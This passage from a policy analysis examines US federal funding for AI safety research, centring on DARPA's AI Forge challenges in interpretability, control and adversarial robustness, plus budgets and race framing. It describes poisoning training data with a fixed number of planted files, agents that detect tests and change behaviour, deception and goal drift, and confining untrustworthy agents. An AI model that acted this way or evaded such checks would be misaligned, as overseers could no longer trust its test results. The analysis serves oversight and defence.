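By late August, the first cycle had closed, 129 institutions were taking part and no projects were active, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed no awards and still gave October 23 as the date for publishing the next schedule. DARPA may have chosen winners without announcing them. Because winners will hold subcontracts with Riverside instead of contracts with DARPA, their awards may not appear in the kind of federal notice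 that disclosed the AIQ and SABER contracts.

### Fifteen research problems

DARPA set five challenges in each of the three fields, which it calls "thrusts".

| | Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find what causes a model's behaviour and predict it | Build models that defer to people when unsure | Withstand poisoned training data |
| 2 | Trace failures that develop over many steps | Record where each part of a system came from | Defend against attackers who adapt |
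| 3 | Automate explanations without making them misleading | Confine agents securely | Keep groups of agents working when some are compromised |
| 4 | Explain an agent's plans and actions | Correct agents while they are running | Protect systems that learn continuously |
| 5 | Judge scientific work done by AI | Design tests that predict performance in use | Create credible measures of robustness |

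DARPA wants interpretability methods that give people explanations they can act on in their jobs, which it calls "operational interpretability". It wants the methods to suit each role, because an analyst and an auditor need different explanations of the same system.

In the challenge on causal interpretability, DARPA wants researchers to explain a model's past decisions and also predict how the mechanisms behind them will behave under stress. Suppose a model finds military vehicles in satellite images, and a researcher has confirmed that an internal feature for tyre tracks causes its reports. The researcher should be able to predict that the model will miss vehicles on paved roads, where they leave no tracks, and then test the prediction on new images. If the explanation passes this test, operators can use it to anticipate failures. DARPA considers the existing academic work promising but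 wants to move it beyond proofs of concept.

Experts have to do much of this analysis by hand, so another challenge is to automate it. The main danger is that an automated system will produce fluent explanations that are wrong. For example, a drone's planning software might avoid every valley because its training data included very few of them, while the explanation for one route is that strong winds were forecast in the valley. A busy operator would probably accept that explanation, but could test it by changing the wind forecast and seeing whether the route changes. DARPA wants this kind of verification to run continuously, so that helpful explanations do not become "a vector for deception".

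DARPA uses "control" broadly to mean making systems carry out human intent. This includes specifying goals, preventing unintended behaviour, correcting it quickly, and keeping human oversight workable as systems become more capable. Only one of the five challenges is about confining an agent that may be untrustworthy.

In the first control challenge, on steerability, DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their own competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. For example, an officer might tell a logistics agent to send fuel to a base by the fastest route. A flood then closes the main road, and the only other route would block the evacuation of a hospital. The order did not cover this case, so the agent should stop and ask. DARPA wants developers to build this behaviour into the model itself because it regards external guardrails as brittle.

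Deference requires the agent to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. If it asks about everything, it saves the officer little work in planning the route. If it is 95 percent confident in situations where it is right only 60 percent of the time, it will not ask when it should. A model that has learned the wrong goal may have no uncertainty about pursuing it. Deference is therefore more likely to help with incomplete instructions than with badly learned goals.

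The last control challenge is to design tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use. This is difficult partly because the worst failures are rare. An agent that completes 1,000 test runs without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, or about 300 serious failures over 100,000 real tasks. DARPA therefore wants methods for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance.

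A capable agent may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, in which case the 1,000 clean runs would give little information about real tasks. DARPA's suggested remedies include benchmarks that keep changing, sudden disruptions during a test, and attempts to provoke deception.

In adversarial robustness, DARPA wants to protect the whole system, from its training data to its use in the field, not only the model. For its first challenge, DARPA assumes that developers cannot check everything in a training set collected from the internet. An attacker can create a hidden flaw by planting a small number of files, and DARPA warns that this number can stay constant as the training set grows. If 300 files are enough, they make up 3 in 10,000 of a million-file set but only 3 in 10 million of a billion-file set. The planted files are therefore harder to find in the larger set,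 though the attack is no harder to carry out.

DARPA suggests limiting how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model. A developer could do this on a small scale by splitting the data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each, and letting the models vote. Suppose 70 of them classify an email as safe and 30 as dangerous. An attacker who had poisoned ten of the parts could have changed at most ten votes, so without the attack the majority for "safe" would still have been at least 60 to 40. This method gives a mathematical guarantee, but it has a serious drawback for large language models, because each of the 100 models would learn from only a hundredth of the data.

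Another challenge concerns systems that learn continuously from new data. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly, but acknowledges that continuous learning gives an enemy constant opportunities to manipulate the system. For example, an intruder could make their network traffic slightly stranger each day until a system that learns from recent traffic accepts it as normal. DARPA has already decided that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, which leaves little room for a team that suspects some military systems should not learn in the field at all.

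### Alignment in the control challenges

DARPA comes closer than the White House to describing these problems as alignment researchers do, because its control challenges clearly cover American models that act against their developers' wishes. It warns of goal misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". It also wants testers to look for deception and for goal drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals.

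The last interpretability challenge includes a related problem, scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. If an AI system proposes a new material and a chemist cannot tell whether the reasoning is sound, she might ask another AI system to look for errors. She then needs a way to tell whether the second system is reliable. DARPA wants methods for testing these automated judges.

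The agencies still present the programme mainly as a way to get AI into wider use. DARPA says its working hypothesis is that this research will speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. NSF quotes Erwin Gianchandani, who heads its technology directorate, as saying that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and a second agenda was out by late November. According to GovSignals, it has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which concerns whether people can justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The challenge on steerability remains, and a new one, "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation", gives more prominence to AI systems that do research themselves. In the first agenda, DARPA had discussed rogue behaviour by such systems only as an application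 of its challenge on confining agents.

Automated explanation and poisoned training data no longer have their own headings, though teams may be able to study them under broader headings, such as keeping AI systems secure after a compromise. Revising the challenges often helps DARPA keep up with the field but makes planning harder for universities. A team that lost in the first cycle can submit a revised idea only if it fits the new challenges.

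### The money

DARPA said in June that it expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. It anticipated "several" awards annually. Ten awards a year in that range would cost $7.5 million to $30 million. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals. The cap covered salaries and overheads, and applicants had to estimate computing costs separately. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million a year plus computing.

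In October, the Department of War gave an official total for AI Forge. Its press release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, announces a cooperation agreement with NSF and lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the initial areas of joint interest. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* gives the same figure and dates the release to October 8. The department did not say which years the $40 million covers, how much each agency will pay, or whether Congress has already provided the money, so the figure is best understood as a plan.

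At the first cycle's maximum award, $40 million would pay for 26 projects, or fewer if it also has to cover computing and Riverside's costs. The sum is large for this field, at twice what NSF offered for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but small for DARPA. Even if DARPA provided all of it in a single year, it would be less than 1 percent of the agency's 2026 budget. In the same press release, the department promised $200 million, starting in fiscal year 2028, for a network of remotely operated laboratories.

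### Does industry neglect this work?

DARPA's argument that these problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack commercial payoff is hard to accept for the three fields. Anthropic has published research that identifies and alters features inside its commercial models, and OpenAI has studied how models behave when they detect a test. Both companies sell agents that can read customers' emails and files, so they have strong commercial reasons to stop attackers from hijacking those agents. Poisoned training data and agents that do not know when to ask for help are also problems for any company that sells a language model.

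The claim is more accurate for some military settings. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them, or evidence strong enough to certify a system for use in combat. Companies also have little reason to give away methods and benchmarks that would help their competitors. AI Forge addresses this reluctance to share, because its teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences.

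DARPA's own plan is to complement commercial research and reduce the risk of these projects until companies will invest in them. This assumes that companies would be interested in results that look promising.

Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, said that some high-risk work needs both companies, which have the largest models and the computing power, and universities, which have the capacity for deep, foundational research. This reason does not depend on the research being neglected. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argued that government and business both need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure, and that this requires more research. That argument would justify public spending even on subjects that companies already study, because their own research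 may not convince outsiders.

Marge's argument depends on the companies sharing what they have. DARPA tells them that by joining they can gain national security credibility and help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. This could let them influence the methods agencies later use to judge their products. In August, however, GovSignals listed thirteen government sponsors and 129 universities as participants but no companies.

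The first cycle offered teams cloud computing, and applicants had to estimate how much computing or how many model credits they would need. Credits normally give access only to a model's outputs, not its internals. Unless companies give academics deeper access to their closed models, many interpretability teams will probably have to work on open models, as users of the National Deep Inference Fabric already do.

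### What short, military projects favour

AI Forge awards are generous per year but short. The table compares them with other awards to outside researchers, including the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Pentagon programme for basic science. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that MURI chose 20 teams from 451 initial applications for fiscal year 2026.

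| Award | Size | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge project, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million, plus computing | 1 year | $1.5 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, larger grants | Up to $1.5 million | 4 years | $375,000 |
| Kitware's AIQ contract | Up to $3.7 million | 3 years | $1.2 million |
| MURI | About $7.5 million | 5 years | $1.5 million |

A five-year award can support a doctoral student from start to finish, while a one-year project ends before most new students have learned the field. One-year projects therefore favour groups that already have the staff and software they need, and work that is likely to produce something to show the Governing Council after 12 months. A team that promises a demonstration in a year has good reason to choose a safe idea, even though DARPA calls the projects "high-risk, high-reward". A theory of how model internals cause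 behaviour, which DARPA wants from its first interpretability challenge, could take much longer than a year.

Short projects suit other parts of the agenda better. A study of attacks on this year's agents needs to be quick, because companies may replace those agents before a longer project ends. Short projects also let DARPA abandon a failed approach after spending $1.5 million instead of $7.5 million. DARPA expects to invite new proposals about every six months.

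Eligibility rules narrow the field further. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, but many AI researchers at American universities cannot propose their own projects. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, which gives small institutions as many chances as Carnegie Mellon or MIT. A university with several strong alignment groups therefore has to leave most of them out, although their members can join another university's bid.

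The national security focus favours problems involving agents, long operations and determined attackers. Some of these are central to alignment, but the challenges do not cover chatbots that flatter their users, encourage emotional dependence or give dangerous advice to teenagers. These behaviours are also alignment failures, because developers do not intend them. DARPA also defines control by what the operator wants, so an agent that faithfully carried out an unlawful order would count as controlled. None of the fifteen challenges is about which orders an agent should refuse.

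The open-source licences could spread some of the benefits beyond the military. A method that detects when a logistics agent's outputs are uncertain might also work for a medical chatbot, but someone else would have to pay to adapt and test it.

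## What the cases show about priorities under race framing

DARPA and NSF justify AI Forge, which covers much of what alignment researchers study, as a way to get AI into use sooner. That argument suits race framing, in which officials describe AI policy mainly as a contest with other states, chiefly China, that the United States must win. Race framing may have made safety research a lower priority, or it may have won the research support by giving it a security rationale. Federal strategy may also have mattered little compared with funding decisions by Congress and the agencies.

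### What each strategy meant by leadership

Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI. His Executive Order 14110 said that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and that the companies and technologies of the future should be "made in America". Under section 2(h), however, this leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" but also includes building safeguards and promoting them abroad, even among competitors. If an American laboratory had found a reliable way to catch a model hiding its goals, persuading Chinese developers to use it would have counted as leadership.

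*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI plan, opens its first chapter (in AGORA's copy) by stating that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. It identifies slow adoption as the main obstacle and attributes it partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology". It also asks the Defense Department to keep comparing how widely security agencies in the United States, competitor countries and hostile countries use AI.

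If the race is measured by adoption, a method that gives officers good reason to trust a model improves America's position, so interpretability research fits the plan well. Sharing the method with China would make both countries safer without putting the United States further ahead, so race framing gives officials little reason to share it. AI Forge only partly follows this logic, because DARPA expects its teams to publish their work under open-source licences, which let anyone use it.

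Competition with China was a concern well before 2025. Trump signed an order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 warned that the country could lose ground to its rivals. From January 2025, competition could override more of the government's other goals. Biden's officials had to balance it against seven or more other principles, depending on the document. Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, to keep only what was consistent with "dominance".

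Vice President JD Vance made the new attitude plain at the AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, saying that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He acknowledged that safety concerns would not disappear. He mainly criticized regulation, especially Europe's, and did not propose cutting any research. Still, officials who wanted to fund safety research now had good reason to describe it in other terms.

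### What scholars expected a race to do

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race existed, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, which slow it down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can raise that chance, particularly when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

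The model suggests that race framing should affect some kinds of safety policy more than others. Officials who fear losing a race will be reluctant to require a government test that delays a company's release by a month. A federal grant for interpretability research does not slow any company down, and if the research succeeds, it could make precautions less burdensome. The main drawback is that the money could have funded other research.

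The record fits the model fairly well. Companies no longer had to report on large models, and when the president again called for pre-release testing in 2026, it was voluntary. Research on interpretability and control gained a heading in the national strategy. The model cannot explain how much money followed, because it does not include budgets and treats governments, if at all, as just another team.

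### The research-priority memos

The White House usually sends agencies a memo on research priorities, signed jointly by the Office of Management and Budget and OSTP, before they write their budget requests. CRA's *Biden Administration Releases R&D Priorities Memo for Next Year's Budget Request* (2023) explains that the memo guides requests that go to the budget office and then to Congress, so it comes long before any grant. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, wrote that the memo for fiscal year 2027 would not directly influence federal spending. The memos are better evidence of what the White House wanted to fund than of what was funded.

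Young and Prabhakar (2023), in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget*, put AI first among seven priorities, two months before Biden signed his executive order on AI. They asked for "trustworthy" AI that protects people's rights and safety, but the research they wanted was meant mostly to help government act. Agencies were to build tools to guide the regulation of AI's risks, try out AI in public services, and develop trustworthy AI systems for national goals. Young and Prabhakar did not mention interpretability, robustness, or control in the sense of keeping AI within human intent. They also asked agencies to measure American competitiveness, which AIP's *White House Sets Research Priorities for Fiscal Year 2025* (2023) identified as new.

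The White House does not appear to have published a memo for fiscal year 2026. One would normally have come out in the summer of 2024, when the agencies were finishing their tasks under Biden's order. If there was none, Biden's officials missed their last regular chance to turn the order into research priorities.

The next memo came two months after the Action Plan. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) complained of federal investments "weighed down by woke ideology" and called for "unrivaled American leadership" in critical technologies. They also asked agencies to fund research on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and on adversarial robustness, and listed better evaluation methods as an additional priority. These priorities match alignment research much more closely than anything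 in the Biden memo, even though the 2025 memo is far more openly about winning.

Ten months later, the same two officials signed the memo for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which no longer called for research on the interpretability, control or robustness of AI systems. The word "control" appears in the engineering sense, as in controlling spacecraft or large experiments. The memo names six national missions, and the one for AI is the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

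An NSF official proposing a new programme on detecting deception in language models could have quoted the White House's own words to her budget office in 2025. In 2026 she would have had to argue that the programme counted as basic computer science or as work that companies neglect, both of which Kratsios and Vought asked for. They wrote that the government's advantage lies in research with distant and widely shared benefits, and they recommended grants of five years or more. A theory of how model internals cause behaviour would suit those terms better than it suits AI Forge's one-year projects. The omission therefore does not rule the research out, but it removes a reason to choose it over everything else on a long list.

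The two officials may have omitted the subject because they thought AI Forge, which had started seven weeks before the 2028 memo, was already dealing with it. But they mentioned other programmes that were already running. They also asked for much more automation of science, with agencies investing in experiments where AI systems "generate hypotheses, conduct experiments, interpret results, and iterate in real time". People would need good methods of supervising such systems, but the memo does not mention this need.

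### The sums by status

The table lists the main sums by status, so amounts in different groups cannot be added together.

| Status | Item | Amount | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | NIST's AI work, including AISI, fiscal 2025 | $47.7 million more | Testing and standards |
| Requested | CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28.0 million | Testing |
| Requested | All federal AI research, fiscal 2026 | $2,823 million | AI in general |
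| Appropriated | AISI, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Testing |
| Appropriated | CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Testing |
| Appropriated | National AI Research Resource, fiscal 2026 | $30 million | AI research in general |
| Awarded | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | At least $11.7 million | Safety research |
| Awarded | National Deep Inference Fabric | $6.2 million by August 2025 | Interpretability |
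| Awarded | TRAILS | $20 million | Trust, law and society |
| Awarded | AIQ, Kitware's contract | Up to $3.7 million | Testing what AI can do |
| Awarded | SABER, BAE Systems' contract | $3.9 million | Attacking military AI |
| Planned | AI Forge | $40 million | Interpretability, control and robustness |

The two sums of $10 million come from explanatory statements, and part of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems money probably came from a private gift.

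Congress has specified funding for the testing institute and for shared computing, while agencies have funded interpretability and control from general accounts that they divide up themselves. A testing institute has a name, a director and a line in a budget table, which makes it easy for a committee to support. Interpretability is a research topic spread over several agencies, which makes it harder for Congress to protect but also harder to cut all at once.

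### What share of AI research is $10 million?

In fiscal year 2024, Congress made up to $10 million available to AISI. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, reported $1,789 million in enacted spending that year in its main AI category. AISI's maximum was equal to about 0.56 percent of that amount.

AISI's share depends on what counts as AI research. NITRD's main category covers projects that are primarily about AI, including "cybersecurity challenges unique to AI" such as the exploitation of flaws in a system's goals. Robots, large datasets and much ordinary cybersecurity belong to other categories. Adding the AI work in those categories raises the total to $2,977.5 million and lowers AISI's share to 0.34 percent.

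The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives still higher actual figures for 2024, with $2,237.0 million in the main category and $1,674.3 million elsewhere. On these figures, AISI's share falls to 0.45 percent of the main category, or 0.26 percent of both together. Some of the increase is emergency money, and some may come from different treatment of defence agencies. NITRD describes its own total as nondefense, although its list of agencies includes several Defense Department offices. The council's tables include DARPA.

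Neither count covers everything. The council lists IARPA as a participant but gives no figures for it, so TrojAI and BENGAL are missing. Both totals also exclude research that AI companies pay for. The $10 million was a ceiling, and the institute mostly did testing. AISI's earmarked money could therefore have been at most 0.3 to 0.6 percent of federal AI research. That share is a poor measure of alignment research as a whole, because the council names interpretability and controllability as a focus of federal spending but gives no separate sum for them.

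### Priority in a shrinking budget

The administration's first full budget request, sent to Congress in May 2025, proposed less federal money for AI research, although race framing might lead one to expect more for research of every kind. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the main AI category would have fallen 22 percent, from an estimated $2,357.4 million in 2025 to $1,834.0 million in 2026, and the whole computing programme would have fallen 33 percent. The council describes the request as supporting the Action Plan, although the plan did not exist until July.

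Part of the gap comes from comparing a request with an estimate of real spending. The council points out that agencies often spend more on popular fields than they requested, so this comparison exaggerates the cut. Comparing two requests is fairer. Biden's last request, for 2025, was $3,316 million for AI research across all categories, and Trump's for 2026 was $2,823 million, 15 percent less. This comparison is also rough, because the two counts may not cover the same defence offices.

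NSF is the clearest case. Zhang reported that the 2026 request would increase AI funding in many of the agency's directorates, but the council's figures show NSF's main AI category falling from $549.4 million to $412.0 million. Both can be true if a few directorates with large AI budgets lost more than the rest gained. AI was a priority only in that it would have been cut by a smaller percentage than the rest of NSF's computing research, which would have raised its share of that research from 28 percent to 49 percent.

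Electronics was the only one of the council's twelve categories due to grow. Under the 2026 request, DARPA's electronics spending would have risen from an estimated $730.8 million in 2025 to $1,001.2 million, while its main AI category would have fallen from an estimated $323.9 million to $241.8 million. Officials who see AI as a race with China have an obvious reason to spend more on chips, but it is less clear why they would cut AI research at the same agency, unless they expected companies to do that research.

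### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a useful comparison because the same administration started it and it also pays researchers to work on AI. Trump launched it in November 2025. The Energy Department called for proposals in March 2026 and announced the first awards on July 22. UW–Madison (2026), which won five, counts 278 awards in all, to universities, national laboratories, companies and non-profits.

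The university's awards range from $500,000 to $750,000 each and fund nine months of work. Its page gives no total for the programme, but if those amounts are typical, the programme's 278 awards would cost between $139 million and $209 million. That is about three and a half to five times the $40 million the Department of War plans for AI Forge. Genesis also moved faster, making awards eight months after its launch. AI Forge had no public awards by late November 2026, sixteen months after the Action Plan called for its research.

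The UW–Madison projects use AI as a tool. One will train models to find connections across different areas of physics, and another will control the hot gas in a fusion reactor in real time. A third will build a group of AI agents to read scientific papers, run simulations and compare the results with field data, so that companies can extract copper and other minerals from difficult deposits. The geoscientists will have to check the agents' conclusions, which is a small example of the scalable oversight problem on DARPA's list. UW–Madison does not describe any of its projects as research on it.

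The comparison is weaker because the Energy Department already had 17 national laboratories with computers, data and staff, while DARPA had to set up a forum and find a nonprofit to run it. Funding AI for science also did not take money from safety research, since the two would have come from different accounts. The comparison still shows how the administration acted when it wanted results quickly, and that it treated AI safety research as less urgent.

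### Did race framing demote safety research?

The case that race framing lowered the priority of alignment research starts with the AI safety institute at NIST. Officials took "safety" out of its name, narrowed the risks it studied, and removed AI safety from the skills they expected of its consortium members. Vance's speech set the tone for these changes. NSF has not repeated its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, and the White House dropped interpretability from its research priorities in 2026 after including it for one year. Meanwhile, hundreds of teams won funding to use AI in science.

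Alignment research had little federal priority to lose. Biden's order did not tell any agency to fund interpretability, and his only available research-priority memo did not mention it. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program predated the order and had no further deadline after January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. Testing, which Biden had made a presidential priority, did lose ground, as did research on bias and misinformation. Trump's strategy was more explicit than Biden's about the narrower field of alignment research.

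General budget cuts also make it hard to tell whether race framing has lowered the priority of safety research. If NSF's spending on AI safety and its spending on all AI research both fell by a quarter in the same year, race framing would not have singled out safety. If safety spending fell by 60 percent instead, a deliberate change would be a much better explanation. Nobody can make this comparison now, because no agency publishes a total for safety research. NSF could settle the question by tagging its grants, which would also make spending easier to track through the change in terms from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence".

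The evidence so far shows that the government gave safety lower priority in the institute's standing and in the duties it placed on companies. The evidence that it did the same with alignment grants is much weaker.

### Did it give the research a rationale that won support?

An argument based on beating China persuaded officials who would probably have ignored one based on caution. The best evidence is a sequence of documents. In July 2025 the White House wrote that poor understanding of AI kept it out of high-stakes national security work. In September Vought and Kratsios asked agencies to fund research to improve that understanding. DARPA and NSF started AI Forge in June 2026, and in October the Department of War listed $40 million for it. Trump also asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget for 2027.

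The national security rationale for interpretability research is older than the race framing. DARPA began funding explainable AI in 2017 because military users had to understand their systems, and it announced AIQ under Biden. The October 2024 memorandum had already named interpretability in a national security context. Trump's officials may have kept a justification that the defence agencies already accepted and dropped the civilian ones. That would explain why DARPA was given AI Forge and why CAISI and NSF are only partners, although their missions might once have led them to run such a programme.

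The rationale favours research that helps officers rely on a system, and it could stop applying once they do. The omission in the 2028 memo may be an early sign of this, or it may only reflect officials' short attention spans. A single omission is not enough evidence to decide between the two.

If the security rationale wins support, it should eventually persuade Congress, as well as the executive branch, to set aside a specific sum for interpretability or control, as Congress has for the testing institute. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year budget that could show whether it will. A bigger AI Forge budget would be weaker evidence, because DARPA can move money into a programme it likes without convincing anyone else.

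### Or did Congress and the agencies matter more?

Congress offered the institute up to $10 million in 2024, when Biden's order was in force and the institute's mission was to make AI safe. It set the same limit in 2026, after Trump had revoked the order and Lutnick had renamed the institute and given it a mission to beat foreign competitors. Funding for NIST's main AI category also changed little, from $41.6 million in 2024 to an estimated $47.1 million in 2025 and $47.8 million in the 2026 request.

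The same is true of NSF on a larger scale. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency by about 55 percent, and Congress refused. A cut that size would probably have hurt most of the early safety grantees more than any change in AI strategy could have. According to Zhang, even Kratsios, who helped write the Action Plan, said in July 2025 that Congress could give the standards institute "statutory cover" for the long-term work the White House wanted from it.

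This explanation accounts well for how much money agencies received but poorly for which subjects they funded. Congress gave DARPA billions of dollars without telling it to study interpretability, and DARPA created AI Forge because the White House asked. NSF's grant terminations in April 2025 followed a statement by its director, not an act of Congress. Even when appropriators keep the total steady, an agency can change what it funds or spend the money so slowly that researchers give up waiting.

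The 2027 budget offers a cleaner test than anything so far, because the White House and Congress have different positions on the same institute. The administration wants $28.0 million for CAISI. If Congress agrees, it will be hard to say whether the security argument or the lawmakers' own interest in testing made the difference. If the institute's budget stays near $10 million, Congress is limiting its funding, whatever strategy is in force. Congress could also give NIST a lump sum, and NIST could pay for the increase by cutting other laboratories, in which case the agency would have made the decision.

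The evidence so far suggests that Congress and the habits of the appropriations process explain most of the funding amounts, which changed little. The strategies explain the much larger changes in which topics officials could defend and which words they used.

### The September 2026 accord

In September 2026, nineteen months after Vance's speech, leading AI companies signed a safety pact with Trump, and he wanted public credit for it. That would be unexpected if race framing had simply driven safety off his agenda.

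The accord's form suits a race, however, because it leaves companies in charge of precautions that might slow them down. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, rivalry distorts decisions about such precautions. A company that keeps the accord strictly while its competitors don't will fall behind, unless someone can check that all of them comply.

The accord cannot fund research, but it could increase the demand for it. A company that promises to control its models has to find out whether they are hiding anything, and outsiders need tools to verify the promise without relying on the company's word. CAISI is the obvious body to develop these tools, but it had stopped publishing its research by November. If the administration asks Congress to fund independent methods of checking the signatories, the security rationale will have produced methods that companies would not have funded themselves.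 If it leaves the checking to the companies, public research on alignment will still depend mainly on DARPA's interest in it.
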